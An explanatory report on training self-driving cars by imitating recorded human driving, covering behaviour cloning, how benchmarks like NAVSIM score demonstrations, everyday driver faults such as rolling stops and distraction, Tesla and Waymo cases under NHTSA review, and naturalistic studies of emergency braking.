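# Human driving as training data for self-driving cars: its quality in routine and emergency situations

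## How a car learns from recorded human driving

A self-driving car needs software that turns readings from its cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers can write much of that software by hand, as rules. They can also use imitation learning, which means recording people driving and training a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, to drive as they did. A recorded stretch of driving that the network learns to reproduce is called a demonstration, and the driver is the demonstrator. A car that learns this way starts with the habits in the recordings. People mostly drive competently in ordinary traffic, though often carelessly, and they meet real emergencies so rarely that few have any practice in them.

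Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, was among the first systems to learn from human driving. It was a small network that learned to keep a vehicle in its lane. NVIDIA returned to the idea in 2016 with DAVE-2, which steered from camera images. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) credit the two systems with showing that a network could replace hand-written rules, though both coped poorly with rare situations.

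Most "end-to-end" systems, in which a single trainable model runs from sensor data to driving decisions, learn by imitating logs of human driving, according to *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026), which proposes an alternative. The marketing director of Wayve, a London company that supplies carmakers, told The Truth About Cars that its system learns to "understand and mimic what human drivers do" from millions of hours of data, with further tuning afterwards (*Wayve System Aims To Mimic Humans As Industry Finds New AI Uses*, 2025). Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that many developers now deploy at least some end-to-end learning, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines it with rules and maps. These developers may not rely on imitation alone, since a company can train an end-to-end model partly by other means. The survey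 by Xu and colleagues treats imitation as a starting point, which reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) then refines.

### One recorded moment

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) is a convenient example because its code, data and training recipe are all public. The model receives the current image from a front camera, the image from one second earlier and the car's speed, and it outputs a path. It can also receive points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. The driving part of its training uses only imitation, on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, compared with the 80,000 hours NVIDIA used for its Alpamayo 1 model. The whole run takes less than a day on one eight-processor machine.

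Suppose one of those recordings shows a driver following a van along a city street at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, when the van's brake lights come on. The model's input is the images and the car's speed at that instant, and its target is the car's position after one, two, three and four seconds. In the recording, the driver eased off, so those positions were 14, 27, 39 and 50 metres further on. A half-trained model might carry the current speed forward and output 14, 28, 42 and 56 metres, missing the target by 0, 1, 3 and 6 metres. The training program adds up the misses, slightly adjusts each of the network's tunable numbers in the direction that would have reduced the total, and goes on to another moment. Training includes no explicit instruction about brake lights, so the network learns to respond to them only if doing so reduces the misses.

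Real systems differ in the details. Chen, Platinsky and colleagues (2021), in *What data do we need for training an AV motion planner?*, trained a planner at Lyft on twelve positions covering the next 1.2 seconds, and their training loss was the sum of the straight-line distances. The Waymo dataset that Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe supplies eight camera views and the car's past four seconds of movement, and takes the next five seconds as the target. (Its recordings mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's own software, so the "demonstrator" is sometimes a machine.)

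The constant-speed guess in the example is a common fault. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the present speed usually predicts the future speed very well. A network that relies on this pattern has a low training loss but brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI traces this failure back to the earliest research on such systems. Its remedy is to withhold the speed reading until the network has learned to interpret the images.

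At a fork where some drivers went left and others right, a training loss that measures distance to one path favours a compromise that runs between the lanes. KE:SAI therefore uses a diffusion planner, which refines random noise step by step into a path and can, in principle, learn both branches and commit to one. The planner learns which branches people took, but its training does not evaluate which branch was wiser.

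### The objective, and what it leaves out

The procedure just described is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, give its objective in the standard form, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log π_θ(a | s)

Here s is a recorded situation and a is what the demonstrator did in it, whether a turn of the wheel or a path over the next few seconds. The sum runs over all N recorded pairs. The Greek letter θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to the demonstrator's action. If that probability is one, its logarithm is zero and the pair adds nothing to the loss; the lower the probability, the more the pair adds. Minimising the loss therefore means adjusting the network so that it assigns high probability to what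 the drivers did. If the network spreads its probability in a bell curve of fixed width around one proposed path, this is the same as minimising the squared distance between the proposed path and the recorded one.

The formula represents only the situation and the action, with no term for a collision, a traffic law or the gap to the van. Each pair has the same weight, 1/N, whether the demonstrator was a driving instructor or somebody reading a text message. The formal framework behind the method does include a reward, a number for how well things went, but *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) states the usual assumption that the learner does not know it. Imitation methods for robot arms also "assume the demonstrations are worth imitating", according to *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026).

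Belkhale and colleagues show that minimising the loss amounts to minimising the divergence between the network's choices and the human drivers' choices in the situations those drivers encountered. A network with unlimited data and a perfect score would therefore reproduce the drivers' habits in the same proportions as in the data, but would learn nothing definite about situations the drivers never encountered. Small errors can carry a car into such situations and then compound.

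### Three meanings of a good demonstration

In the earlier example, the driver might have been following the van at eight metres, a little over half a second at 50 km/h. The van braked gently, the driver eased off in time, and both arrived unharmed. Would this be a good demonstration for a self-driving car to learn from?

A recording of a driver following too closely could easily pass an automatic check for safety and lawfulness. If the car didn't crash, stayed in its lane and kept under the speed limit, the driving was probably safe and lawful judged by its outcome. Traffic codes forbid following too closely, but they often don't specify a distance that the check could use.

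The driver's choice was poor compared with the other actions available. Dropping back to a two-second gap, 28 metres, would have delayed the driver very little and left room for a hard stop. The choice was poor whether or not the van stopped hard, so a safe outcome is weak evidence of a good action. *From Likelihood to Utility* (2026) gives a similar example from recorded data. The human driver went straight on at an intersection, and a rule-based benchmark scored the path 87.5 out of 100 because of the risk of colliding with a vehicle approaching on the left. A path that shifted slightly to the right scored higher. The example shows that the recorded path and the best-scoring path can differ, but it is little evidence of how often they do, because the scene is one of three chosen to showcase a new planner and the benchmark's rules are debatable.

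The remaining test is consistency with what other good drivers do, which depends on who counts as good. A half-second following gap is normal on a road where everyone keeps one, but it stands out against a panel of careful drivers. Careful drivers also differ among themselves. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) attributes most of the variety in valid driving to speed and much less to the choice of path, and warns that such ambiguity gives a model unreliable guidance. An unusual action may even be the best one. Xu and colleagues at Waymo point out that a car might reasonably partly leave the road to escape an emergency, which common scoring rules penalise heavily.

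Researchers do not keep these meanings apart, and they add several more. Belkhale and colleagues found "data quality" used both for the demonstrator's skill and for how many different situations the data cover. They define a dataset as good to the extent that a network trained on it stays in the situations the demonstrator visits. In several sets of human demonstrations, they found that less consistent actions often went with worse performance by the trained robot. However, data from a driver who consistently tailgates could also count as good by their definition. Sojib and colleagues use "quality" to mean smoothness of movement, whether or not the robot finished its task. Chen and colleagues use it to mean the quality of the sensors, so their finding that a lower-quality dataset gave better results than a high-quality one a tenth its size does not apply to careless driving.

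### Three meanings of confidence

"Confidence" is equally ambiguous. *How Sure is the Driver?* (Bontje and Zgonnikov, 2024), a study of drivers deciding whether to turn left through a gap in traffic, defines felt confidence as a person's own estimate of the probability that their decision is correct. Ordinary driving logs, such as camera and speedometer recordings, show the turn but not how sure the driver was about making it.

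In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) define a confidence score as the probability that a given piece of recorded behaviour is optimal. They argue that someone other than the demonstrator can supply the score, because judging takes less skill than doing. A basketball fan, for example, can spot a bad pass without being able to make a good one. One reason they give for wanting such scores is that limited attention and distractions keep people from always acting optimally, which applies directly to driving.

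Model uncertainty is a property of the trained network. One way to estimate it is to have the network generate many candidate paths for the same instant and measure how far they spread. The planner in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates 128 paths, and a simple safety rule using these paths raised the planner's score on a simulated driving benchmark by 1.7%.

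The driver, the rater and the network can differ in how confident they are about driving near the van. The driver may have felt entirely sure. A rater watching the recording might give it a one-in-five chance of being good driving. A network trained on thousands of similar recordings could return 128 nearly identical paths, each eight metres behind the van, because those recordings agreed. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual performance, therefore has to be assessed separately for each of them.

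### Testing what the model has learned

The easiest way to test a driving model is to repeat the training comparison on recordings it has not seen. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes this kind of open-loop test as replaying recorded driving and measuring how closely the model imitates it, while the model's own actions have no effect on what happens next. The usual measure is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. The constant-speed plan in the van example has a displacement error of 2.5 metres, the average of 0, 1, 3 and 6. Some researchers also report the error at the last point alone, which is 6 metres in this example.

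In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car. Chen and colleagues had their planner propose a path, moved the simulated car to the first point on it, and gave the planner a new view from there. They repeated this until the scene ended, the car hit something, or it strayed too far from the recording, and then counted collisions. Researchers run most closed-loop tests in simulation for safety, and the simulated traffic should react to the model's driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares simulation without such reactions to "stepping into a video replay", where the other cars move but don't respond to the model.

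Displacement error is a poor guide to closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving models. The model with the smallest displacement error had the second-worst closed-loop score. Across all seven, smaller errors tended to go with better driving, but the rank correlation was only −0.36 and could easily be due to chance in such a small sample (p = 0.43). Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, offer a cleaner comparison because they varied one design within a single study. Compressing the planner's view of its surroundings raised the share of simulated routes it completed successfully from 36% to 57%, while its path error only fell from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. The planner learned from a rule-based program,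 so this result is evidence about the error measure but not about human driving.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains this partly by noting that an open-loop test examines the model only in situations the recorded driver reached, whereas a model that drives must handle situations created by its own actions. Open-loop measures also penalize valid alternatives to the recorded path, and they usually ignore broken rules and other road users' reactions. Closed-loop results have weaknesses too, because they depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a path into steering.

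NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, falls between displacement error and closed-loop testing. It replays recorded traffic but scores a four-second plan by rules. A plan that causes a collision or leaves the road loses most or all of its score; otherwise the score averages progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. Across eight models, a small sample, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop performance, far higher than for displacement error. The score in NAVSIM's second version still depends partly on the human driver, because it waives the penalty for breaking a rule wherever the recorded driver broke it too.

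For the car eight metres behind the van, a model's score depends largely on the choice of test. Displacement error is zero for a model that copies the human driver's gap exactly, and it grows with every metre that a more careful model drops back. A closed-loop test that counts collisions would penalise the copied gap only if the simulated van braked hard.

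## Faults in ordinary human driving, and whether deployed systems copy them

The driver eight metres behind the van would look unremarkable in a recording of everyday traffic. Researchers study ordinary driving through naturalistic driving studies, in which they fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and record them driving as usual. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), a very large American study of this kind, collected the data discussed here between 2011 and 2013.

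Tom Dingus, director of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, led an analysis of these recordings in 2016. He said that drivers were doing something other than driving "over half the time" (quoted on the blog kenthink7, 2016). His examples included using phones and radios, looking at things unrelated to driving, and interacting with passengers, so the figure includes a lot of fairly harmless behaviour. Phone use alone is less common. *Drivers’ Braking Behavior Affected by Cognitive Distractions*, a simulator study, cites a US government estimate that 9.7% of drivers used a mobile phone while driving in 2018. It also cites phone records showing that 557 American drivers averaged 1.6 texts and 1.2 calls per hour of driving. If the people in an 1,800-hour dataset like KE:SAI's behaved the same way, the dataset would include nearly 2,900 texts and 2,200 calls, though paid test drivers would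 presumably text and call less.

### Why careless driving passes as good data

Very little of this faulty driving ends in a crash. Dingus and colleagues examined more than 900 crashes, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). They measured risk against "model driving", in which the driver was sober, alert and attentive to the road. Distraction doubled the risk of a crash and was a factor in 68.3% of the crashes, according to the extracts in Likelier's *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*.

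A developer who discarded every recording that ended in a crash would still keep almost all of the distracted driving, because even distracted drivers rarely crash. Suppose, for illustration, that an attentive driver crashes once in 500,000 miles and a distracted one once in 250,000. At an average of 30 mph, the distracted driver would go more than 8,000 hours between crashes, over four times the length of KE:SAI's whole dataset. Ordinary driving logs don't usually include video of the driver, so the only sign of distraction may be a slightly late response to a brake light.

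Virginia Tech reports that travelling well above the speed limit multiplied the risk of a crash by about 13, though most speeding trips still end without one. Tailgating hardly appeared in the crashes. Neither finding shows how much of the time people speed or tailgate, and drivers may tailgate often even though it rarely appears in these crashes. Crash records therefore seem to be a poor tool for removing tailgating from a training set.

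Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, according to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*. He was citing data that Tesla had analysed. The article doesn't define a stop, and counting a car that creeps forward at 1 mph as stopped might raise the figure a lot. If the figure is even roughly right, though, a network trained on such data by behaviour cloning would put nearly all of its probability on rolling through rather than on the lawful full stop.

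Drivers also differ in ways that aren't faults. One leaves a two-second gap and another three, and some pull away from a light faster than others. The network's inputs don't include the driver's temperament or hurry, so nearly identical inputs are paired with different targets, and the training loss can favour a compromise between them. Averaging 48 and 52 km/h on a clear road is harmless. But if half the drivers halt at a stop sign and the other half roll through at 8 km/h, the average is a 4 km/h roll that no driver performed. A diffusion planner could avoid that compromise but would still roll through about half the time.

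Driving customs also vary by place, so a habit that is normal in one city may be an error in another. The Truth About Cars reports that Wayve's test cars visited more than 400 locations on three continents within six months, partly so that the system could learn how drivers in each region behave.

### What human driving scores on NAVSIM

Recorded human driving scores 94.8 out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark's standard test set of about 12,000 scenes, according to *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), a paper on a planner that learns without human demonstrations, gives the same figure.

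Of the score's five parts, avoiding collisions and staying on the road are multipliers, which fall to zero after a failure, or to a half if the car hits a static object. In the average of the other three, progress and time to collision each have a weight of five and comfort has a weight of two. The human drivers scored 100 on both multipliers, 100 for time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress, which gives:

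(5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9) / 12 = 94.8

Nearly all of the missing 5.2 points are therefore for progress. NAVSIM compares the distance each driver covered with an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that has the exact positions of surrounding objects and a detailed map. Driving less far than this estimate is not obviously a fault. *TerraTransfer++* reports that PDM-Closed scores only 89.1 overall, and 94.6 for avoiding collisions, where the human drivers score 100. A planner can gain points on the human drivers in this benchmark by covering more distance, without being any safer.

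The drivers' perfect safety marks are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the benchmark's creators removed every scene in which the human driver scored below 80. A collision or a departure from the road limits the score to 50, and a failed time-to-collision check limits it to 7/12 of the points, or 58, so any driver left in the benchmark must have scored 100 on all three safety measures. The creators sensibly wanted to exclude annotation errors, which cause many of the low scores. For example, a wrongly drawn outline of a neighbouring car can produce a collision that never happened. But the same filter would also remove real dangerous driving.

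Before any filtering, human driving scored 91. A car that held its speed and direction scored 79, because in most of the recordings the car is standing still or going straight at a steady speed. The creators removed these easy scenes too, and this car's score fell to about 21 on the test set. The unfiltered 91 probably better reflects everyday driving, although it mixes drivers' real faults with annotation errors that can't be separated out.

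Most of the everyday faults described earlier don't lower the score on this benchmark. None of the score's five parts compares the car's speed with the limit, and *NAVSIM* acknowledges that the score ignores stop signs and traffic lights. A full stop may even lose the car progress points. Following distance affects the score only through the time-to-collision check, which projects the car forward at its current speed. A car that matches the van's speed isn't closing on it, so even an eight-metre gap can pass.

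*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the benchmark's second version, which adds checks such as traffic-light compliance and lane keeping. But this version waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the recorded driver also broke it, so a model that copied a human driver running a red light would lose no points.

*NAVSIM* offers weak evidence that models pick up smooth driving from people. All the planners it tested that had learned from human driving scored at least 99.8 for comfort, and the paper attributes this to imitation. However, a car that held a constant speed scored 100, so a high comfort score doesn't require imitating people.

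### A human-like fault that engineers programmed

A self-driving car that drives like a careless person on a public road may have learned to do so from people. It may also have misread the road, or its engineers may have intended the behaviour. The rolling stops that led to Tesla's 2022 recall, for example, are documented as intentional.

In October 2020, Tesla released a feature called "rolling stop" to some users of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise at all times. The feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. Tesla described the conditions for this in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US safety regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The driver had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be approaching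 the stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature through a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it. A bystander would have thought the car had learned a common human habit, but the filing describes a designed function with explicit conditions. Resemblance to human driving is therefore weak evidence of imitation without some knowledge of how the software came to behave that way.

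Tesla's later software is more likely to have copied human faults. In August 2023, Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of FSD, in which a neural network took over the driving decisions. According to InsideEVs, version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that". During the drive, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy's 0.5% figure came up in this context. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it.

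Tesla's self-driving network probably learned to roll through stop signs from human drivers. Tesla says that almost all the drivers in its data did this and that it had to train the network specially to stop. Even after that training, the car rolled through a stop sign during a demonstration drive. Proving that the network copied the drivers would require comparing networks trained with and without the rolling stops, which can't be done from a single drive.

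### The investigation of Tesla's traffic violations

NHTSA opened a broader investigation of FSD on October 7, 2025, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla ran a red light at an intersection. Other reports describe cars moving into oncoming lanes, trying to turn the wrong way onto a road, or going straight from a turn-only lane. NHTSA is particularly interested in whether such moves happen too suddenly for the supervising driver to prevent them.

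By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports submitted under a standing federal order, and four media reports. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency added violations at railway crossings and asked the company to explain the causes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended the deadline for Tesla's answers about its own tests and software changes to April 13, 2026. In early September 2026, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reported that the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of the process, and had not led to a recall. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, a later stage.

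NHTSA's opening document contains no finding about training data, so we can only guess whether the cars copied these violations from people. Some of the cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the intersection, which is not a common human habit. People do lawfully turn right on red after stopping in most of the United States, and a network could conceivably have applied that pattern too broadly, but there is no direct evidence that this happened. Sina reports that investigators inferred that the fault was in the software's decisions, not its detection of the light. That conclusion isn't in the opening document, which includes complaints that the car failed to detect or display the signal correctly.

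Tesla's cars were already going straight on from turn-only lanes, which looks like something an impatient driver would do, when they ran older software with many hand-written rules. Fortune (2023) reported that this fault was among the reasons for Tesla's recall of 362,758 vehicles in February 2023, along with incomplete stops and failures to follow speed limits. Tesla moved FSD to an end-to-end network only in 2024, first for city driving and then, at the end of September, for motorways (Fortune, 2025).

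### A hundred days in Queensland

Zuduo Zheng, a transport engineer at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues drove a Tesla Model Y with FSD in Australia every day for more than 100 days. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) reports over 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation. The car often drove smoothly and precisely, but no trip went from start to finish without an intervention.

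Most of the events happened in everyday situations. The car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge. It had trouble with complex roundabouts and mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians. When the car ahead stopped near a railway crossing, Zheng braked hard because FSD might otherwise have stopped on the tracks.

Most of these faults suggest that FSD did not copy them from human drivers. Zheng describes the surprising and sometimes dangerous ones as mistakes that an experienced driver wouldn't make, and several seem to come from misreading the road. A possible exception is a merge where neither FSD nor the other car slowed down, since two stubborn people might have done the same. The test is limited evidence because it used one car in one region, and Zheng's article doesn't give the distance driven or compare FSD with human drivers on the same roads.

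A self-driving car that speeds through a school zone may seem to be copying human drivers when it has misread the limit. The researchers had to intervene more than 90% of the time where a speed limit applied only at certain hours. On one evening, FSD slowed down for a school-zone limit that had expired hours earlier. That suggests it has difficulty working out when the limit applies, though the network might have learned bad habits from human drivers as well.

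The same ambiguity affects a newer complaint about Tesla's driverless taxis. A petition to NHTSA in September 2026 alleged that they exceed the posted limits in active school zones. In October the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and began with four reports and no crashes. The speeding is still only alleged, and there is no evidence yet about its cause.

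### Assertive Waymos

Waymo's taxis had a reputation for extreme politeness until late 2025. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, collects accounts of a change. A pedestrian in San Francisco said a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front end. Another reportedly set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. The best-supported account is of an illegal U-turn in San Bruno, California, which two police officers saw. The report of a rolling stop is much weaker because it comes from a resident who heard about it from a friend. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

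Waymo confirmed that it had deliberately changed the driving style. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. As an example, he said that a person would cross the double yellow line to get past a delivery truck blocking the lane, and that Waymo's cars now do the same. He would not comment on particular violations.

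Ludwick presents human behaviour as a standard for the cars but doesn't explain how they came to meet it. Waymo could have given assertive demonstrations more weight in training, changed the reward in reinforcement learning, or rewritten a rule about yellow lines. The idea that the cars copied demonstrations is therefore a guess, and a less natural one than for Tesla's rolling stop, because Waymo has given another reason for the general change. An illegal U-turn could also happen because the car failed to detect a sign.

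Greater assertiveness also doesn't necessarily mean more danger. After 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. But that comparison doesn't isolate the period after the change to more assertive driving, so it doesn't show whether the new style is as safe as the old one.

### How companies choose whom to copy

Outsiders could judge these cases better if companies published how they select demonstrations, but their public statements describe the aim and little of the method. Tesla says on its *Article 39* page, which concerns European approval of FSD, that its network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It lists this approach among the ways FSD is incompatible with an international regulation on driver assistance. During the 2023 demonstration, Musk said that data quality was very important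 and that large amounts of mediocre data did not improve driving. Neither statement includes a threshold for quality or makes clear whether a safe driver who rolls through stop signs would qualify.

Musk has also said that only about one mile in 10,000 is useful for training, according to Teslarati. This implies severe selection, but a mile might be useful because the situation is unusual, not because the driver is especially good. Wayve's marketing director said that the company's data come from its own cars and other fleets, and that further tuning brings the model to "very expert like performance", but she did not explain who counts as an expert. By contrast, NAVSIM's cut-off of 80 points is public, so anyone can work out which human faults it removes and which it leaves in.

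Strict selection would also have drawbacks. If Elluswamy's figure is right, a company that kept only full stops would discard 199 of every 200 recorded approaches to a stop sign. In many of the remaining recordings, the driver may have stopped only because another car was crossing in front. A network trained on those recordings could learn to stop for cross traffic and still roll through when the road was clear.

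## What drivers do in emergencies

Following a van at eight metres causes no trouble while the van slows gently. But if both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h and the van brakes at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road, a following driver who doesn't slow down will hit it in about 1.4 seconds.

In that time the driver has to notice that the van is getting closer, judge that this is more than routine slowing, choose whether to brake, steer or both, and carry out the maneuver well enough. Any of these steps can go wrong. A driver who is looking at a phone notices late. One who expects the van to turn off the road may see it slowing but wait to respond. Another may respond promptly but press the pedal too softly. A late response in a training set could therefore have any of several causes.

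### Why no single reaction time exists

McLaughlin (2007), in *Analytic Assessment of Collision Avoidance Systems and Driver Dynamic Performance*, notes that collision-warning systems depend on assumptions about how quickly people respond and how hard they brake. An influential review by Green in 2000 gave reaction times of 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for events the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for common surprises such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for events such as a vehicle suddenly crossing the driver's path.

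Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, argue that such figures don't describe real emergencies. They collected 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a car, truck or bus ran into the vehicle ahead or almost did. (In a near-crash, a sudden evasive manoeuvre prevents the collision.) Most of the recordings came from SHRP2, and the rest from commercial fleets in the United States and Africa. For each event they estimated "looming", which is how fast the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view compared with its current size:

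τ⁻¹ = θ̇ / θ

Here θ is the angle the vehicle takes up in the driver's view, and θ̇ is how fast that angle is growing. If a van takes up 10 degrees and the angle is growing by 2 degrees a second, the ratio θ̇/θ is 0.2 per second. Its inverse, five seconds, is roughly the time left before a collision if the closing speed stays the same.

Drivers usually braked soon after the ratio reached about 0.2. In 142 events, the driver had looked away, and the ratio was already that high when they looked back. All but one of these drivers started braking within a second, after 0.42 seconds on average, and they tended to brake sooner when the danger was more urgent. Timing varied more among the 122 drivers who were watching the road as the danger grew. Of these, 80 braked within a second after the ratio reached 0.2, 20 had already braked, and 22 took longer.

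The brake lights of the vehicle ahead were a poor starting point for measuring drivers' reaction times. In 59% of the events, they were on throughout the driver's last look at the road, so the driver had no change in the lights to react to. When they did come on during that look, the driver usually braked more than a second later, and in some cases five or six seconds later.

A driver who always brakes half a second after the looming ratio reaches 0.2 can still have very different measured reaction times. If the driver is 8 metres behind a van that brakes hard, the ratio reaches 0.2 almost at once, and the driver brakes 0.7 seconds after the van does. If the gap is 28 metres and the van brakes just as hard, the delay is 1.2 seconds. If the van instead slows at a gentle 2 metres per second squared from 28 metres ahead, the delay is 2.8 seconds. The driver is equally alert in all three cases,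 but the reaction time measured from when the brake lights come on would be four times as long in the last case as in the first.

Simulator studies show the same pattern. Markkula and colleagues compared four studies of one basic scenario, in which a car overtakes and then unexpectedly brakes. Average reaction times ranged from about one to three seconds, depending on speeds, gaps and how hard the car braked. A timing rule derived from the real-road events explained 73% of the variation between these averages. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't just result from how the researchers selected their crashes and near-crashes.

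Drivers' expectations also affect when they brake. Markkula and colleagues suggest that evidence for braking builds up in the driver's mind until it crosses a threshold. Looming and brake lights add to this evidence, while a turn signal on the vehicle ahead may subtract from it, because the driver expects that vehicle to leave the lane. Markkula and colleagues offer anecdotal support from some of the most delayed responses in their recordings. For example, some drivers responded late when a slower vehicle signalled that it was leaving the motorway, but then stayed in its lane and stopped.

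*Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues) turns the idea into a general method, which measures response time from the moment events begin to contradict what the driver expects. This requires a measure of surprise. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) uses a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict where each vehicle will be a moment later. Its simplest measure is the negative logarithm of the probability of what then happens. An outcome with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. The paper applies this and three other measures to two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Two examples are enough to illustrate the method but not to test it, and the network's predictions may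 differ from what the driver who was there expected.

### Braking and steering

*Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) has the most detailed evidence on how drivers choose a manoeuvre. It covers 278 events in which the recorded driver nearly hit the vehicle ahead and only 8 in which the driver did hit it. It leaves out events in which the car never exceeded 54 km/h, so it doesn't cover slow queues. Reviewers watched the videos and noted where the driver was looking, what else the driver was doing, and whether there was room to escape into another lane.

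In 255 events the driver only braked. In the other 31 the driver braked and then steered into another lane. The reviewers judged that an escape path was feasible in 180 events, so at least 149 drivers had one but stayed in their lane. After becoming aware of the danger, 132 drivers glanced towards a possible escape path.

The recordings can't show how often steering would have been better for those 149 drivers, because each event shows the outcome of only one choice. Nearly all the drivers avoided a crash by braking, and a swerve might have caused a different crash. Braking in a straight line also reduces the force of any collision that still happens, and it doesn't require the driver to guess correctly about traffic alongside. The reviewers had time to study the video, while each driver may have had a second or two to decide whether the next lane was clear.

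Sarkar and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which manoeuvre a driver would choose. The best predictors were how close the collision was when the driver first saw the danger and when the driver reacted, followed by whether there was an escape path. Drivers without an escape path generally just braked. In one representative set of decision rules, drivers who reacted about four seconds or less before the collision also tended to just brake, even when the next lane was free.

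The model's reported accuracy of 96% is probably too high. Always predicting "brake" would have been right 89% of the time. Because there were so few steering events, the researchers copied them at random until there were about as many as braking events. The published percentages are consistent with a test on 145 events, 70 of which involved steering, but only 31 drivers in the whole study steered. The test must therefore have included copies, and the model had probably trained on some of the same events. The factors it identified are plausible, but the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well they would predict a new driver's choice.

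The driver was doing a secondary task in 190 of the 286 events, or 66%, but drivers in the same programme were doing something other than driving over half the time anyway, by Dingus's count. The two figures may use different definitions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the added risk. The secondary task had little influence on whether the driver braked or steered. The direction and length of the driver's last glance away from the road mattered more.

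### Drivers who seem to do nothing

Drivers respond much worse in crash records. Sarkar and colleagues cite an analysis of a US government crash database that found no avoidance response in 68% of crashes. If that were typical, most recordings of emergencies would show drivers crashing without trying to avoid the collision.

Video evidence contradicts this, at least for rear-end collisions. Markkula and colleagues analysed the manoeuvres in 323 of their events and found that drivers braked in 309 (96%), only steered in four and did nothing in ten. All ten events in which the driver did nothing were crashes, but drivers still braked in about 90% of crashes.

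Part of the difference comes from which drivers the researchers counted. Markkula and colleagues excluded drivers whose eyes had been closed and those who never looked back at the road before the collision or the closest approach. These drivers are the most likely to have done nothing, but excluding them can't explain the whole gap. The study began with 116 crashes and dropped 17 for various reasons. Even if all 17 of those drivers had failed to respond, the total who didn't respond would be 27 out of 116, or 23%, far below 68%.

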